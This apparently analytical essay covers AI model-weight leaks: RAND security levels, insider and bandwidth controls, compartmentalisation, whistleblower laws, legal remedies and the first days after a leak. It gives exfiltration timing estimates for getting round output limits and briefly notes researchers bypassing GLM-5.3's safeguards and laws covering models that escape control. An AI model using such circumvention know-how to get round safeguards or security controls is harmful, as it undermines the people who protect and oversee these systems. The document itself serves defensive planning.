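GLM-5.3 offers a better test than any past leak, because Z.ai gave everyone a model with strong cyber abilities and safeguards that Fasano and colleagues could bypass at least 64 per cent of the time. Investigators could compare how quickly attackers exploited flaws once fixes were published, before and after August 2026. They could also look for the model on seized computers and record how often defenders used it. If attacks of the kind GLM-5.3 can build became no more common over a year or two, while criminals could run it cheaply, the fears would look overstated. If those attacks increased and attacks beyond its ability did not, there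 would be a much stronger case for preventing leaks of more capable models. Closed models and defences will improve over the same period, so a change in the total number of attacks would reveal little about GLM-5.3's effect.

Assessing biological risk requires a different kind of evidence, because one rare event could matter more than years without one. Researchers could randomly assign people to do a harmless laboratory task with a restricted model whose safeguards are off, with the best open-weight model, or with neither. The difference between the first two groups' results would be an estimate of what a leak of the restricted model would add.

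## What firms can do before and after a leak

How much protection a model needs depends on what a leak would add to the models people already have. An old model like miqu needs little. A firm that trains something like Mythos has far more to lose, and it has to take most of its precautions beforehand because it can't recall a leaked file.

### Keeping the weights from leaving

RAND's five security levels describe what a firm would probably need to withstand increasingly capable attackers, and each level includes everything in the levels below. At level 2, the firm keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems that it monitors. Other controls do little without this step, because a thief will look for a copy the firm has forgotten. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

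Level 3 is the first to address insiders. One of its most important measures is to let fewer people read the full weights, but RAND's experts disagreed about how few. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The LLaMA leak, which followed a release to many people, supports the stricter view. But engineers who have to ask a colleague whenever they need the weights work more slowly, and may resent not having access themselves.

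An interface that lets people use the weights without copying them reduces this drawback. A researcher could see how one part of the model responds to a question but would have no command for downloading that part. RAND noted that most work doesn't require free access to the full weights. The restricted environment that the senators asked Meta about could have worked this way. Some experiments would need commands the interface lacks, though, and researchers would depend on the firm to add them.

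At level 4, the firm also builds hardware limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which slows theft because the file is so large. A machine that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 200 customers, at about four bytes per token, needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 289 days to leave, compared with 76 minutes at the speed of Presser's LLaMA download. However, a thief who quantised the model to a quarter of its size and sent different pieces through a hundred such machines could finish in about 17 hours.

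RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. Both could be right about different systems. A low limit can work for a machine that only answers customers, but not for engineers who move new models between data centres.

RAND's level 3 measures for sensitive operations include approval by more than one person, so a lone leaker would need an accomplice. In Nevo's example of fifty employees, the chance that at least one is willing to leak is 64 per cent, but the chance that at least two are is 26 per cent. Those two would still have to find each other, although colleagues who are angry about the same decision might do so easily. The approver also has to read each request properly, which is unlikely if forty arrive every day. The measure guards against leaks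 by staff, but no publicly known leak of weights has been traced to the developer's own staff.

Outsiders with approved access have caused more trouble. A customer's employee apparently leaked miqu, and the group that used Mythos got in through a vendor's systems. At security level 2, RAND recommends that firms review their vendors' security, and at level 3 that they require it to match their own. Firms can also give contractors a login instead of the model file, with a separate login for each person that is canceled when that person's work ends.

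Another level 3 measure limits how many requests one set of credentials can make. Going by OpenAI's totals, Sora's early users averaged about six requests a day each. If each key had been limited to 20 requests a day, visitors to the protesters' page would have used up the page's allowance in about 17 minutes, rather than having access for three hours, unless other testers had lent their keys. The limit would also have frustrated artists trying to finish a film.

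A firm worried mainly about ideological leakers can reasonably aim for level 3. RAND designed levels 4 and 5 to defend against attacks by states, and considered level 5 unachievable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed detailed requirements for level 5. The experts disagreed most about measures at levels 4 and 5 that would hurt productivity, collaboration and the firm's culture.

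### Know-how that fits into a conversation

Controls on files can't protect what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in RAND's July 2026 report, point out that someone can pass on some technical insights in a brief conversation or by letting someone else see a screen. A disillusioned researcher could write up a training method from memory and post it online. The firm would detect no large transfer and would have no login to cancel.

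The report identifies 44 ways to obtain such insights. The main defence it describes is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole of a valuable method. The lower levels of protection mostly extend ordinary need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification, separate networks and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

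Those restrictions could seriously damage research, because people often solve problems by talking to colleagues who work on something else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each firm to decide which insights are important enough to justify that damage. A firm could tightly protect the few methods that would most help a rival and let its staff discuss the rest. Ideological leakers are probably a smaller part of this problem than insiders who leak for money, since a training method doesn't give the public a model to run.

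### Giving people less reason to leak

A firm can also address people's reasons for leaking, for example by publishing a plan for which models it will open and when. It might promise to release a model's weights once open-weight models match its performance, which at recent rates would often take less than a year. An employee who believes in openness would then have less reason to risk their career on a leak, because it would make the model public only a few months early.

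The SDXL leak suggests that such a plan won't deter everyone. Breaking the promise could be worse than never making it, because people who joined the firm partly for its openness would have a new grievance and might have access to the files.

Firms could start by paying testers. Paying 300 artists $1,000 a month for nine months would have cost OpenAI $2.7 million, a small sum for a company of its size. OpenAI could also have let them publish criticism and finished videos without approval, as long as they kept specified technical details confidential. Nobody knows whether these steps would have prevented the Sora protest.

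Employees need to be able to take their objections to someone who can change the decision and has to explain the outcome. The firm should let employees whose objections are rejected say publicly that they disagree, and accept that this will lead to some embarrassing headlines.

Critics of strict security argue that secrecy and surveillance create the resentment firms are trying to guard against, and there is some evidence for this. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later complained in an open letter that confidentiality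 agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

The best reply is that a firm can protect its files without silencing its staff. Kokotajlo objected to a limit on what he could say, but an interface that prevents copying only stops people from taking files. Rules that also apply to executives don't single anyone out for their opinions. The letter's signatories did not publish a model, so their case shows that secrecy causes anger, but not that it causes leaks.

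This reply is weaker for know-how, because protecting it means restricting conversations. It is also weaker for some of RAND's level 4 measures, such as occasionally testing employees' integrity, because employees who discover the tests may well trust the firm less.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Some potential leakers want to expose a danger or lawbreaking, and whistleblower protection gives them a way to do so without leaking. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

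The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

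California's SB 53 gives this protection only to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that this group might include everyone in information security or only a few safety specialists, and that the law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators. It adds that the state can fine a firm at most $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

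California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, according to LawAI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, and follow, a description of how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. An employee appalled by poor security can therefore report it instead of leaking the model to prove the point.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects more people, including contractors' staff, self-employed people, volunteers and former employees, and nobody can sign away their rights under it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also protected people who report violations of the EU's AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warned that some member states might be slow to apply it. People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report anonymously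 in any EU language through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The directive also protects some people who go public. They must usually have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

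Publishing a model's weights is unlikely to qualify for whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects reports to particular people and authorities, not to the public. The European directive protects people only for disclosing information they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach of the law, and a firm doesn't generally break the law by keeping a model closed. Even if the model behaves illegally, test results or internal messages will usually be enough to show it. If an investigator needs the model itself, the employee can tell the regulator where it is.

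An intruder has even less protection, because the directive doesn't excuse people who commit a separate crime to get the information. The Sora artists might have counted as self-employed people or volunteers, but they would have had to identify a breach of EU law, and they complained mainly about a bad deal.

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. In May 2025, six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations, including a firm's failure to respond properly to a specific public danger. Its lead sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress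 doesn't pass the bill before new members take office in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Another federal bill could weaken state law. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks on a proposal to have the government check whether developers take reasonable precautions. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. It was unclear whether that would affect SB 53's whistleblower protections, and Reuters thought the proposal unlikely to become law.

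### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

After a leak, a firm's simplest legal claim is usually breach of contract. Employees, testers and approved researchers have normally agreed to keep the material confidential, so the firm doesn't have to prove that they broke into anything or wanted money. But the agreement doesn't bind strangers who download the file, and few individuals could pay for the loss of an expensive model.

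Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed anything, if they knew or should have known that someone had taken the material improperly. Under American law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because other people don't generally know it. A firm that sent its weights to thousands of applicants might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps. Once the file is on thousands of computers, the weights may also no longer count as a trade secret. The firm can still sue the leaker for destroying the secret, but it has a much weaker claim against someone who downloads the file a year later.

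Trade-secret law also protects some disclosures in the public interest. American law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The EU's rules, reproduced by EU Monitor, preserve freedom of expression and of the media. That protection would help a journalist reporting on Suno's training data more than a person who posts a model.

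The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. It would cover the intruders at Anlatan and Suno, and probably anyone who guessed a way into Mythos. It is a poor fit for an approved researcher who leaks what they were given, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't violate the act merely by misusing information they were entitled to obtain.

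Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. American law requires a human author, and nobody chooses the billions of numbers that a training program produces. A developer can argue that people selected the data, the architecture and the settings, much as a photographer chooses a scene that the camera then records. The case for protecting source code is stronger, at least where programmers wrote it themselves.

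Firms can send takedown notices without first settling whether model weights are copyrightable, because websites generally remove the material to protect themselves from liability. If the uploader objects, the website may restore the file unless the firm sues, usually within two weeks. In that lawsuit, the firm might have to persuade a judge that weights are copyrightable. But the uploader has to give a real name and address to object, which an anonymous leaker has good reason not to do.

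In public, the firms in the best-known cases did much less than the law might have allowed. Meta and Anlatan sent takedown notices, Mistral proposed a credit line, and OpenAI paused its testers' access. These responses don't show whether any of the firms also went to the police, sued someone or settled privately. A firm may have good reasons to avoid court, since a trial would draw more attention to the leak and could turn a protester into a martyr.

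### The first days after a leak

The table shows which steps still help after each kind of leak.

| Step | Access leak | File leak |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | Ends the leak | Protects only what the leaker hasn't copied yet |
| Identify the source | Logs usually show which login was responsible | A recipient mark or download link may show whose copy it was |
| Warn people | Useful if visitors could do harm or reach customers' data | Useful to defenders, and to people who might download an infected copy |
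| Request removals | Takes down shared keys and copied pages | Makes the file harder to find, but leaves torrents and private copies |
| Publish officially | Seldom relevant | Gives people a safe copy, but can't restore secrecy |

The firm should save its logs and then revoke only as much access as it needs to stop the leak. OpenAI paused everyone's access to Sora, which shut out about 280 testers who weren't involved. A full pause is reasonable for a few hours if the firm can't tell which key is being used for the leak, but a longer one risks giving the other testers a grievance too. After a file leak, the firm still needs to cancel the suspected source's access, because that person may be able to reach a newer model.

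A login or recipient mark doesn't prove who the leaker was, so the firm should ask the customer or employee for an explanation before accusing them. It should also find out what the leaker wants. OpenAI could have negotiated with the Sora artists and restored their access, but a leaker who has already posted a file can't take it back.

Who the firm needs to warn depends on what leaked. If an intruder has customers' details, as happened at Suno, those customers need to know. If the leaked model is good at cyberattacks, software makers need to know immediately, because they may have lost their head start on fixing vulnerabilities. The firm could also publish the genuine file's hash so that people can avoid copies infected with malware. That would be sensible for a model like miqu, but for a dangerous model it would mainly help people confirm that their copy was genuine.

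The law doesn't always require a firm to give these warnings. SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights to the state within 15 days, but only if the theft has resulted in death or injury. None of the known leaks of weights would clearly have met that condition. A firm that wants defenders to have time to prepare has to warn them on its own initiative.

Removal requests work best when they are quick and narrow. The firm can start with websites where people can run the model without technical skill, since those users are the least likely to look for a torrent. It should list the exact files, because a broad notice can take down lawful work, as Anthropic's did after the Claude Code leak. Once copies are widespread, more notices may only draw attention to them.

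After a leak, the firm has to decide whether to release the model officially. For an old or harmless model, an official release gives people a clean file, accurate instructions and a licence, and lets researchers use it openly. Releasing a dangerous model would be a mistake even if it has already leaked, because many people who would never search for a stolen file would download an official one. An official release also rewards the leaker and may encourage others. A firm with a published release plan can reduce that problem by applying the same test it would have used without the leak.
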